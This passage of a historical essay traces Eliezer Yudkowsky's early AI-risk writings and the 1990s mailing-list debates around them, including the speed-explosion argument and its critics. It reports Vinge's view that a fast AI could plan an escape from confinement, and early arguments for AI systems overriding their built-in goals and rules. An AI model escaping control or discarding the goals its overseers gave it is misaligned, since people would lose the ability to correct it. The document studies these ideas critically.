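# Yudkowsky's early AI risk writings, from self-published essays to an Oxford University Press chapter

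## Who wrote these texts, when, and why their origin is disputed

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born in Chicago on 11 September 1979) is an American writer and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher, best known for warning that a machine more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. He left middle school because of chronic illness, did not attend high school or college, and taught himself the subjects he writes about. In 2000 he founded a non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, where he still works. Most people who have heard of him know him through later work: the discussion site LessWrong, which he started in 2009, a 2023 article in *Time* that called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares.

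Three older texts show how Yudkowsky arrived at his views on AI risk. He was seventeen when he wrote the first and in his late twenties when Oxford University Press published the last.

| Year | Text | What it is | Venue (the channel of publication) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | "Staring into the Singularity" | An essay urging the fastest possible route to superhuman intelligence | His own web page |
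| 2001 | "Creating Friendly AI" | A book-length design for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them | The Singularity Institute |
| 2008 | "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" | A chapter on what AI could do to humanity's chances of survival | *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, Oxford University Press |

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first version of the essay to 18 November 1996. Its only source for that date is the author's own page, which carries a later revision of the essay, numbered 1.2.5.

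Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, cited the 2008 chapter in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss it in the standard undergraduate textbook on AI. The dispute over where these texts came from is therefore partly a dispute over the origins of AI risk research.

### The two ideas he started from

All three texts share a picture of the future that Yudkowsky did not invent. Its older half comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the result would be what Good called an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in intelligence. Good wrote that the first such machine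 would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument shows only that the machine could outdo human designers, not that each round of redesign would gain as much as the one before. If the first round adds ten points of ability, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, the total gain never passes twenty and there is no explosion.

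The word "singularity" is older than its present meaning. The mathematician Stan Ulam recalled John von Neumann talking in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history, by which von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress going ever faster. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used the word more narrowly for the creation of intelligence greater than human. He argued that after that event "our old models must be discarded", because forecasters would be trying to predict minds better than their own. Yudkowsky's texts use the word in roughly Vinge's sense.

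Vinge listed four routes to the event: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He argued for a runaway by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die with it, while humans can test changes in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests faster still would open a comparable gap between themselves and us. He said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it might never happen, for instance if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed.

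Vinge was more pessimistic about safety than Good. He thought confinement would fail because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards would have years to plan an escape in what were minutes for them. He also expected built-in rules to fail, because rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able, and competition would favour machines without them. He thought the same competition would defeat any government ban. He named human extinction as one possible outcome, but he also wrote that people could still set the initial conditions, and that some starting points might be less hostile than others. Most of the ideas that Yudkowsky rearranged between 1996 and 2008 were therefore in print before he began, including an objection to his 2001 attempt to design a powerful AI's goals so that it stayed safe.

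### Where people discussed this in the 1990s

Few academics took the subject seriously. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Vinge had read his paper at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, then published it in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. People who wanted to argue about the subject every day did so by email.

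Yudkowsky announced his early work on the Extropians list, an email discussion list of technological optimists run by the Extropy Institute. Globaia, an organisation that has published a digest of work by two critics of the movement, dates the institute from 1988 to 2006 and names Max More and Tom Morrow as its founders. Extropians used "extropy", their imagined opposite of entropy, to mean intelligence, order and vitality growing without limit. One of the two critics, the philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres, discusses the movement in an interview for Tribune, *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025). Torres calls Extropianism the first organized modern movement of transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits. Torres also describes it as "very libertarian" and says Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* was on its official reading list.

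The first text appeared on a personal web page. To publish one in 1996, an author typed the text, added the tags that tell a browser how to display it, copied the file to a computer connected to the internet, and told people the address. No editor or referee had to approve it. The author could overwrite the file at any time, and the old version disappeared unless somebody had kept a copy. The author also chose whether to include the publisher, place and date, which a printed book usually gives on its title page.

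### Silicon Valley or somewhere else

Some critics treat the idea that AI could end humanity as a product of Silicon Valley ideology, and the label matters to them because it suggests whose interests the idea serves. The best-known version of this criticism comes from Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, founder of the research institute DAIR. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which introduces the paper, presents it as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) became a dominant goal of the field. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls these ideologies "a central reason" why companies such as OpenAI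 and Google DeepMind pursue AGI.

Globaia's digest of Gebru and Torres's paper describes Yudkowsky as an active Extropian in the 1990s, the founder of the Singularity Institute and LessWrong, and someone who once predicted the Singularity for 2025. The digest doesn't mention any of the three texts or any place where he wrote. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation from 2023, Torres says that Yudkowsky's views shifted in the early 2000s, when he grew more anxious that the Singularity might destroy humanity instead of bringing paradise. That shift falls between the first text and the last.

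When Gebru and Torres discuss origins, they mostly mean intellectual ancestry. In the reference entry *TESCREAL*, Torres traces the movement to twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. A central figure in the digest is Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru calls California "the mecca of eugenics in the 20th century" and mentions writers who have connected that history with the founders of AI research. This claim is about the field's background, and its truth doesn't depend on where Yudkowsky lived.

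In *More Everything Forever*, the science journalist Adam Becker (2025) criticizes what his publisher calls "Silicon Valley's foolish obsession with immortality, AI paradise and limitless growth". The publisher names Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman. Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, similarly introduces the book as a study of ideas "driving Silicon Valley leaders". Both descriptions concern what powerful people believe now, not who first wrote the ideas down or for which readers.

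Other accounts give more weight to places outside Silicon Valley. Burden and his co-authors begin with Alan Turing and Good, continue through Vinge to Yudkowsky's institute, and give equal space to Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. They don't set out to rebut the Silicon Valley story, but a reader of their chapter would think of Oxford at least as readily as California. Ozy Brennan raises a different objection, that the grouping is too loose to explain much. In Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label "actually tell[s] us anything", while describing the beliefs it covers as popular in Silicon Valley.

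Hardly anyone disputes that last point, but an idea can become influential in a place where it did not originate. Torres's own entry dates the movement to the early 1990s and its enormous influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015, seven years after the latest of the three texts. A text written far from San Francisco could also have had Californian funding, or been aimed at Californian programmers from the start. The critics' evidence concerns the ideas' ancestry and later adoption, so it does not settle how closely the texts were tied to Silicon Valley between 1996 and 2008.

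### Six questions in place of one

Asking where these texts were written raises at least six separate questions: where the author lived, where each text was published, who read it, who paid, whom the author said he was addressing, and who reviewed or edited it.

The answers need different kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead. A home address shows whom an author could meet in person, which may matter little if he discusses his ideas mainly by email. An imprint can mislead because an organisation that moves may put its new address on an old document. A mailing list's archive shows who replied but not who read without replying. Financial records can identify a donor without showing whether the donor influenced the text. A stated audience is evidence of whom the author hoped to reach, but those people may never have read the work. Review is the hardest to see from outside, because thanks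 to named readers show that somebody commented but not that the author changed anything in response.

Which facts about the texts' origin matter depends on the accusation. If the accusation is that technology money bought the argument, the relevant facts are who paid and when. If it is that a libertarian subculture shaped the argument, the author's readers and correspondents matter far more than where he lived. If it is that the argument never faced competent criticism, the relevant people are the editors and reviewers.

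An invented case shows how far the answers can scatter. Ana, a retired nurse, writes a pamphlet about infections in hospitals.

| Question | Answer for Ana's pamphlet |
|---|---|
| Where did the author live? | Halifax, Canada |
| Where did she publish it? | On a web page, through a hosting company in Texas |
| Who read it? | Mostly members of an Australian nurses' email list |
| Who paid? | A foundation in Geneva |
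| Whom did she say she was addressing? | Health ministers in West Africa |
| Who reviewed or edited it? | A surgeon in Dublin, as a favour |

Six years later Ana takes a job with a charity in Boston. The charity reissues the pamphlet with "Boston" on the cover, and the city's hospitals adopt its advice. A historian working from the cover would call it a Boston pamphlet. Boston did make it famous, but none of the six answers is Boston.

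## "Staring into the Singularity", 1996: a web essay that urged speed

On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he had "created and published" two web pages (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*), which confirms the date that Timelines Wiki gives for the essay. He described "Staring into the Singularity" as an attempt to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". He wrote that it also explained why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity, and that it contained an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The other page, "Algernon's Law", was a guide to raising human intelligence with the technology of the day.

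"Staring into the Singularity" argued for haste, in contrast to Yudkowsky's later warnings about AI. He wanted people to create minds smarter than their own as soon as they could, and he thought those minds would deal with whatever came next.

### Why he wanted to hurry

After some list members accused him of "Singularity-worship", Yudkowsky (1996) replied on 3 December with *Re: Singularity-worship*, which set out the reasoning behind the Interim Meaning. He argued that people want most things for the sake of something else. Someone crosses a room to fetch a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. Tracing these subgoals upwards usually leads to a goal that evolution or upbringing installed and that the person has never justified. He defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that justifies itself. He had not found it, but he thought a much smarter mind might, so the most sensible thing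 to do in the meantime was to create that mind.

He reasoned in the same way about safety, concluding that a mind that questioned all its goals would also look for the Meaning of Life, and would behave ethically if what it found could override its built-in goals. He thought that building in fixed rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, could backfire badly. He wrote that "ethically speaking" he did not "care if we get ground up for spare atoms" if human lives turned out to have no objective meaning.

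This depends on some goal being right for every possible mind, and on a mind that discovered the goal acting on it. Yudkowsky established neither in the message. A chess program that somehow learned what justice requires would still go on choosing chess moves unless something in its design connected that knowledge to its choices. He stated the second point as a condition, but still told the list flatly that the "Powers", his word for superhuman minds, would be ethical. He later rejected the case for haste.

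Yudkowsky knew that other people expected disaster. On 30 November, in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, he outlined a letter that would introduce the Singularity to outsiders (Yudkowsky, 1996). It had entries for a "doomsday faction", whose fear he said "could be true", and for "gray goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines might consume the planet. He included both partly because a threat holds a reader's attention. The entry after the doomsday faction was meant to make the Singularity attractive again, because "We don't want federal bans on nanotech."

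In an earlier message on 2 December, also headed *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) put improving human intelligence first on his list of things to work on, followed by nanotechnology, faster computers and finally AI. He doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything as complicated as an AI.

### The speed argument

AI is nevertheless at the centre of the essay's best-known passage. Laurel Papworth, who writes about online communities, copied the opening of a later version into her blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005). It begins with the familiar trend that computing speed doubles every two years. The next sentence changes this to two years "of work", because engineers' work, rather than the passage of time, makes computers faster. The third makes it "two subjective years of work", meaning two years as the researchers experience them.

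That last change matters once the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve. When the computers' speed doubles, the AIs do two years of thinking in one calendar year. If AIs reach human level and take over the research, their speed doubles after two years. The next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months, and so on. The endless series of doublings takes four years in total.

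If the first doubling takes T years, the total is T + T/2 + T/4 + ... = 2T. After n doublings the time elapsed is 2T(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which approaches 2T without passing it. Nearly all the growth comes at the end. With T at two years, the tenth doubling, which makes the machines about a thousand times faster than at the start, is complete a day and a half before the four years end.

Yudkowsky used slightly different numbers in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996), which he wrote on 28 November to someone whom *Fortune* magazine had interviewed about nanotechnology. In its "Quick Intro To The Singularity", speed doubled every eighteen months, so the series added up to three years. He estimated the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and current computers at 10¹², and dated the Singularity to approximately 2025. Computers had to become 100,000 times faster, which takes between sixteen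 and seventeen doublings, or about twenty-five years. That leads to late 2021, and the final three years lead to late 2024, which is consistent with his date.

In the same message he called these arguments "actually totally implausible". He compared them to calculating that bacteria in a dish, doubling at a steady rate, would outweigh the world in four days. He thought the argument was too optimistic because real bacteria run out of food, but also too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. Two days later he told the list that the doubling argument was the easiest to understand and worked as an "Attention-catcher".

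The argument's weak point is its assumption that every doubling needs the same amount of work. Engineers usually find the easy improvements first. Suppose that each doubling needs r times as much thinking as the one before. Because the machines doing the thinking are also twice as fast each time, each doubling takes r/2 times as long as the last. If r is below 2, the total time is 2T/(2 − r), where T is the time the first doubling takes. With T at two years, the total is four years when r is 1, eight years when r is 1.5, and forty years when r is 1.9. When r is 2, the added speed and difficulty cancel out, so every doubling takes two years and the AIs make no difference to the trend. If r is above 2, progress slows down.

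Two years later, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) left open how far an AI could improve itself. It describes a "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AI that starts below human level and redesigns itself. Each gain in intelligence would let the AI write more efficient code for itself, which would make it more intelligent again. If the gains became too small, the process would stall at what he called a bottleneck. He wrote that self-improvement might continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or die out far above human level, "Depending on who you ask".

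Yudkowsky was answering Max More, a founder of the Extropy Institute, who thought human-level AI likely but doubted that superhuman AI would follow immediately. Yudkowsky admitted that his own Algernon's Law could support More. Under that law, any simple enhancement of the human mind must carry a net evolutionary disadvantage, since otherwise evolution would probably have adopted it already. People are all about equally intelligent, and minds in general might get stuck at that level. Yudkowsky replied that evolution wires human brains and people cannot rewire their own, so the human case is weak evidence about a program that can edit itself. He conceded that More "could be right", but guessed that a stall at human level would last ten years at most.

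### Why he thought smarter minds were unpredictable

Faster computers alone would only make thinking faster, but the essay's stated subject was minds that think better. In a passage he quoted to the list on 3 December, Yudkowsky defined smartness as the measure of four things: what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He compared the gap between inventing and comprehending to the gap between P and NP, two classes of problem in computer science. A computer can solve problems in P quickly. For problems in NP, it can quickly check a proposed answer but may take far longer to find one, much as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it.

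He then imagined a "Perceptual Transcend", after which everything a mind could previously invent becomes obvious to it, and everything it could previously only understand becomes obvious in retrospect. An adult sees as a whole the word that a child reads letter by letter. After one Perceptual Transcend, a mind would similarly take in all of human knowledge as people now take in a picture. Yudkowsky thought that enough computing power would make this "fairly easy to engineer". He said he had invented the idea in about thirty seconds, and he left open whether new kinds of thought would appear at the next level. In the worst case, he wrote, progress would become automatic and involve no conscious creativity.

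His other evidence was personal. He said he was still finding things he had missed in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* years after first reading it, and knew he would never match Hofstadter. He had also written a small simulation program while, by his account, a medicine had switched off his creative abilities. The program took him days to write and kept crashing, but he later fixed and improved it in about fifteen minutes. Yudkowsky asked the list to magnify that difference a few hundred times, and concluded that there was no point in discussing any problem in a world that contained smarter minds.

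These anecdotes support a narrower claim than the one he made. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster, but can still predict that the grandmaster will win. Similarly, people who knew what a superhuman mind wanted might know something about its results even if they couldn't foresee its methods.

The idea that nobody can predict what smarter minds will do also conflicts with his own case for haste. If it is true, nobody can know whether those minds will be ethical, yet on 2 December he answered that question with "of course". He could reply that he had reasoned only from how goals work and had not tried to imagine their thoughts. But if so, people can predict at least some things about minds smarter than their own, and they can ask in advance whether such a mind would be dangerous.

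### The speed argument in academic philosophy

The speed argument predates the essay. In a 2010 article on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers credited it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who had published it in 1985 in "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence". Chalmers quoted Yudkowsky's version for its brevity, slightly misquoting its title as "Staring at the Singularity". He distinguished this "speed explosion" from the intelligence explosion that Good had described. Fast hardware alone might produce a mind that does a century of thinking in a day but is no smarter than its designers.

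David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thinks both ideas assume far too much growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he denies that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude above ours. He points out that rapid growth often levels off, and cites a 1960 model in which world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing on the same curve.

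One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty US-approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of computer chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at their usual pace only because the industry spent ever more money and labour on them. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

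Thorstad's chip figures are less damaging than they sound once they are put into the formula for r. Forty-three years contain about twenty-one two-year doublings. If the work needed for a doubling rose eighteen-fold in that time, it rose by about 14 per cent from one doubling to the next, so r was about 1.14. That is well below 2, and the series would add up to about four years and eight months instead of four years. The estimate assumes that doubling researchers' speed is as good as doubling their number, and that r would stay the same far beyond anything yet built. Even so, research can become much harder without preventing a speed explosion. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for the singularity hypothesis already allow for falling research productivity.

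His point about bottlenecks weakens the argument more. He borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes can be sped up and the rest cannot. However fast the improved parts become, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Chip-making has similar slow parts, because somebody has to build factories and test physical objects. If every new generation of computers needs a year of such work, however quickly the AIs think, then no doubling can take less than a year and speed never reaches infinity. Ten doublings would take about fourteen years, ten for the physical work and four for the thinking. That thousandfold gain would still beat the old trend, which needs twenty years, but it would be far slower than the explosion the essay describes.

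The same arithmetic helps answer the essay's opening question of what happens when "computer-based AIs are doing the research". In 2026 AI systems do part of AI research, so the question is no longer entirely hypothetical, but the series in the essay begins only when they do all of it. If AIs did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, research would go ten times faster and then stay at that speed. The share of a laboratory's work that AI does therefore can't by itself show whether a speed explosion has begun. To find out, researchers would have to measure whether successive improvements are taking less time, and how much more work each one needs than the last.

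### What the first version contained

Chalmers dated the words he quoted to 1996, but the surviving copies of the essay are later. A link-sharing site lists *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) under the date 27 May 2001. Surviving copies also mention the Singularity Institute, which did not exist until July 2000, so Yudkowsky must have changed the text after that.

Yudkowsky revised other old pages too. The surviving copy of *The Plan to Singularity* has a modification date of 25 April 2001 and a note that presents its strategies as a fallback. The best evidence for the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" is therefore what he wrote about it on the mailing list in the weeks after he published it.

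| Part of the essay | Earliest evidence | Was it in the first version? |
|---|---|---|
| The call to reach the Singularity as fast as possible | Announcement, 18 November 1996 | Yes |
| The claim that smarter minds are incomprehensible | Announcement, 18 November 1996 | Yes |
| The speed argument, in some form | Message of 28 November 1996, which refers readers to the page for a fuller account | Very probably |
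| The definition of smartness and the Perceptual Transcend | Quotations in his message of 3 December 1996 | Very probably |
| The exact opening lines about doubling speeds | Later copies | Unknown |
| The date 2021 for the Singularity | Papworth's copy, 2005 | Unknown |
| References to the Singularity Institute | Copies revised after July 2000 | No |

Two entries are marked "very probably" because Yudkowsky may have edited the page during its first two weeks. The date is the most doubtful item. In Papworth's copy it is 2021, calculated from computing speeds and an estimate for the brain, the same method that gave Yudkowsky 2025 in November 1996. He may have changed the inputs later, or used different ones on the page and in his message. On 30 November he also told the list that the Singularity might quite possibly come before the turn of the century, and that he had said so on his web page.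 Anyone who cites the essay for a prediction should therefore say which version it comes from.

### Where he wrote it, and for whom

Yudkowsky almost certainly wrote the essay in the Chicago area, although no document from 1996 gives his home address. According to a profile in the news outlet DT Next, he grew up in Chicago and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. In June 2000, just after moving to Atlanta, Yudkowsky (2000) told the list in *Re: Will Atlanta change Eliezer?* that he had previously lived in Chicago.

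The essay's web address also suggests that Yudkowsky lived near Chicago. The archived announcement has lost its links, but his message of 30 November gives the address, which was in a personal directory called "eliezer" on the site of Tezcat, short for Tezcatlipoca, a Chicago internet provider. Celestin Company's *Providers of Commercial Internet Access (POCIA) Directory* (1995) lists Tezcatlipoca, Inc. with a telephone number in area code 312, which covered central Chicago. An account there doesn't prove that he lived nearby, but most people then connected to the internet by telephone and had a good reason to choose a provider they could reach with a local call.

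The readers who can be identified were on the Extropians list, where some argued with Yudkowsky and at least one said he hated "this silly meme". Yudkowsky hoped for many more readers. He announced the page as being of interest to "all humans on the planet Earth", and on 30 November he said the introductory letter's sole aim was to spread the idea to most of humanity as soon as possible. He wanted the letter to use the word "Extropian" only if necessary, because it should promote the Singularity and not "the cult phenomenon". He wrote to the person in *Fortune* for a similar reason, complaining that the Extropians had talked about making contact and then done nothing.

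Nobody is known to have paid Yudkowsky for the essay. His institute was founded almost four years later, and a personal page required little more than an internet account, though who paid for that account is unknown. There is also no sign that the essay had an editor or reviewer. The surviving objections come from list members who replied after he had put the page online. By 2 December he was telling them that he had spent enough time on the discussion and had work to do.

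## Mailing lists and the readers he wrote for, 1996 to 2000

Yudkowsky published his next texts on web pages without an editor, as he had with "Staring into the Singularity". Criticism came from mailing lists, which forwarded each member's email to every subscriber. Anyone could answer, usually by copying the sentences they disputed and typing an objection underneath. Yudkowsky would argue back, change the page if he wanted to, and give it a new version number, as programmers do with software.

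### "Coding a Transhuman AI"

On 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) announced "A fairly massive tome, about halfway complete at 210K", or roughly 35,000 words, to the Extropians list in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*. He put the unfinished version online because the list was starting a two-week discussion of the Singularity and he might not finish in time. He credited Max More, who doubted that human-level AI would lead straight to superhuman AI. While listing the properties of a seed AI that bore on More's question, Yudkowsky had realized that those properties needed a page of their own. Three days after the announcement, he directed another member to a "newly-available section" on neural networks.

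"Coding a Transhuman AI" explained how to build a seed AI out of "domdules", short for domain modules. Each would let the AI represent things in one subject, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts affected its goals, and invent designs to serve them. With a module for a company's cash flow, the AI might store payments and dates, notice that a customer always pays late, work out that this threatens the company's ability to pay wages, and devise a new billing schedule.

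The most important module would deal with computer code. Yudkowsky called it a "codic cortex", by analogy with the visual cortex, which processes sight. People have no codic cortex, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter. An AI that could perceive code directly would write it far better, and could improve itself because it was made of code.

Yudkowsky did not want to give the AI fixed goals, and he titled one section "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". His alternative, an "interim goal system", built the Interim Meaning of Life from 1996 into the AI. The AI would try to become more intelligent until it could find out which goals were right. Yudkowsky thought this design was also safer, because an AI whose reasoning went wrong would lose its grounds for doing anything and stop, whereas one with built-in goals would carry on. But bad reasoning could just as easily convince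 the AI of a wrong goal, which it would then keep pursuing.

### The discussion of September 1998

Robin Hanson, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley, organised the discussion. Hanson (1998) wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, including Yudkowsky, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could then join a debate on the Extropians list. According to Hanson's notice, *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19* (1998), Vinge and the commenters would receive every message to the list with "singularity" in its subject line.

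One dispute was over whether people could know anything about life after the Singularity. Hal Finney, a programmer, responded to the common claim that people could understand superhuman minds no better than insects understand people. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, he wrote, but it treats people as large animals to avoid, and that crude model works. He suggested that people might make similarly crude but useful predictions about minds far beyond their own. Nick Bostrom added that if the future were completely unpredictable, nobody could tell which actions would help the Singularity go well, so nobody would have any reason to try. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published a book on the subject the year before, wanted hard thinking and public debate instead of reverence.

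Vinge conceded part of the argument. Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and he found it hard to object to the milder phrase "qualitatively less understandable". Yudkowsky had also changed his position. In 1996 he had called it futile to discuss life after the Singularity, but he now thought the debate needed "a specific model using challengeable assumptions", a phrase Hanson quoted back to him.

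Bostrom also objected to a central part of Yudkowsky's view of AI. He thought it was a mistake to expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to abandon its goals for a worthier one. People might do that, but a machine need not share human psychology. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence's only goal could be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. Such a machine would be strange to build, but its intelligence would not lead it to give up that goal.

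In his own comment, Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view, repeating his belief from 1996 that superhuman minds would discover what was right and act on it. He warned readers that his first loyalty was to the Singularity, not humanity, and wrote that if such minds exterminated people, they would have compelling reasons. But he admitted that if morality was arbitrary, he could be "suicidally wrong".

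### Hanson's objections to explosive growth

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about how fast AI would progress. Hanson thought AI advanced through many small insights that took years of reading and experience to gather. Yudkowsky thought the history of AI consisted of "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures", so he expected a seed AI to get stuck, leap ahead and get stuck again. In *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) asked what Yudkowsky based this on, if not on other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work".

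A week later, Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be "the only person here willing to defend" sudden and very rapid economic growth. He asked which comparisons Yudkowsky would accept, suggesting the evolution of life, animal learning, the growth of cities and scientific progress, among others. Yudkowsky objected that he was not alone, and named the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler as allies. Hanson asked why, if so many people agreed, he could find no coherent analysis that was "published (i.e., subject to editorial review)".

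The closest thing he had found to a coherent argument for explosive growth was on Yudkowsky's own page, in "Staring into the Singularity". On 18 September he copied its speed argument into a message and attacked it. If more thinking produced faster doublings, he wrote, computers should have improved faster as more people worked on them. He believed the doubling time had not fallen in proportion to the growth in researchers over the past half-century, though he gave no figures and asked whether anyone had them. He doubted doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

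Hanson's message also preserves some of the essay's wording from 1998. In that version, computers would match human beings in about 2035. The copy that Papworth posted in 2005 puts the Singularity in 2021, so Yudkowsky probably changed the calculation in between.

He replied the same day that he had meant the passage as an illustration, not a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified extending the eighteen-month doubling time forever, and he thought the scenario implausible because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in intelligence itself. He still thought it illustrated how, once machines affected the rate of progress, better machines would produce faster progress, which would produce better machines, and the human record would no longer be a guide.

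This reply does not answer Hanson, because such feedback can still slow down if each doubling is enough harder than the last, and Hanson's point about researchers suggested that doublings were getting harder. Yudkowsky also offered a personal estimate, which nobody on the list could test. He thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a mind with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

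Yudkowsky had no editor to ask him to remove or repair an argument that he himself called implausible. Readers on the mailing list could only object, and the argument still opened the copy of the essay that Papworth found seven years later. But he did write "Coding a Transhuman AI" in response to More's doubt, and the September debate on the list led to "Singularity Analysis", in which he answered objections under the names of the people who had made them. He wrote that he regretted limiting the page to people who already knew the issues "to the extent of staking a personal position".

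In "Singularity Analysis" he also answered More by imagining the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten him in 1997. This Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, and the computer would check a million moves for him in a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine with every human ability would be far above human level, because it would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. He therefore expected AI to get stuck earlier, when it could speed up its own code but did not yet understand its overall design. This argument weakens More's objection only for a machine with the whole range of human abilities. Yudkowsky accepted that a machine with part of that range might perform at human level for years, if it had no spare computing power.

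The discussion appeared in print fifteen years later in *The Transhumanist Reader*, as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). The catalogue entry for the discussion lists eight authors, including Bostrom, Hanson and More but not Yudkowsky.

### Where the participants were

Email addresses, signatures and the time zones on messages give some idea of where people were writing from, although people can keep an address after moving.

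| Participant | Evidence | Place it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge | Post at San Diego State University | San Diego, California |
| Robin Hanson | Signature giving a university address | Berkeley, California |
| Hal Finney | Address with a regional internet provider | Probably Santa Barbara, California |
| Damien Sullivan, who argued that people could understand superhuman minds | Address at the California Institute of Technology | Pasadena, California |
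| Damien Broderick | Address at the University of Melbourne | Melbourne, Australia |
| Mitchell Porter, who joined the debate | Australian internet provider | Australia |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Messages stamped with US Central time | Consistent with Chicago |

Four of the seven point to California, which is more than chance would suggest. But only Berkeley is in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Hanson, Yudkowsky's most persistent critic, was there as a health policy scholar.

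### A list for people with money

By the spring of 1999 Yudkowsky wanted a different kind of reader. On 5 April, in *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians about a new list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He said it would open on 11 April. The charter gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th", which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* repeats, but this is almost certainly a slip, since 11 March 1999 was a Thursday and 11 April was a Sunday.

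Yudkowsky complained that the Extropians list had too little practical discussion, too many poor messages, and nobody with the resources to do anything. He hoped the new list would attract "Internet tycoons or science-fiction authors or AI researchers". Members needed his approval, and he said he would apply different standards to different people. Because the movement had many intelligent people but little money, he would admit "any random millionaire" who thought they might be interested.

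He also limited what members could discuss. They could not debate whether a future was desirable in principle, and they had to take philosophy, ethics and morality back to the Extropians. A member could publish an article, another could respond and the author could reply, but any further exchange required a new article. These rules suited a group trying to start projects, but they also kept objections like Bostrom's off the list where Yudkowsky hoped to meet his funders.

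### "The Plan to Singularity"

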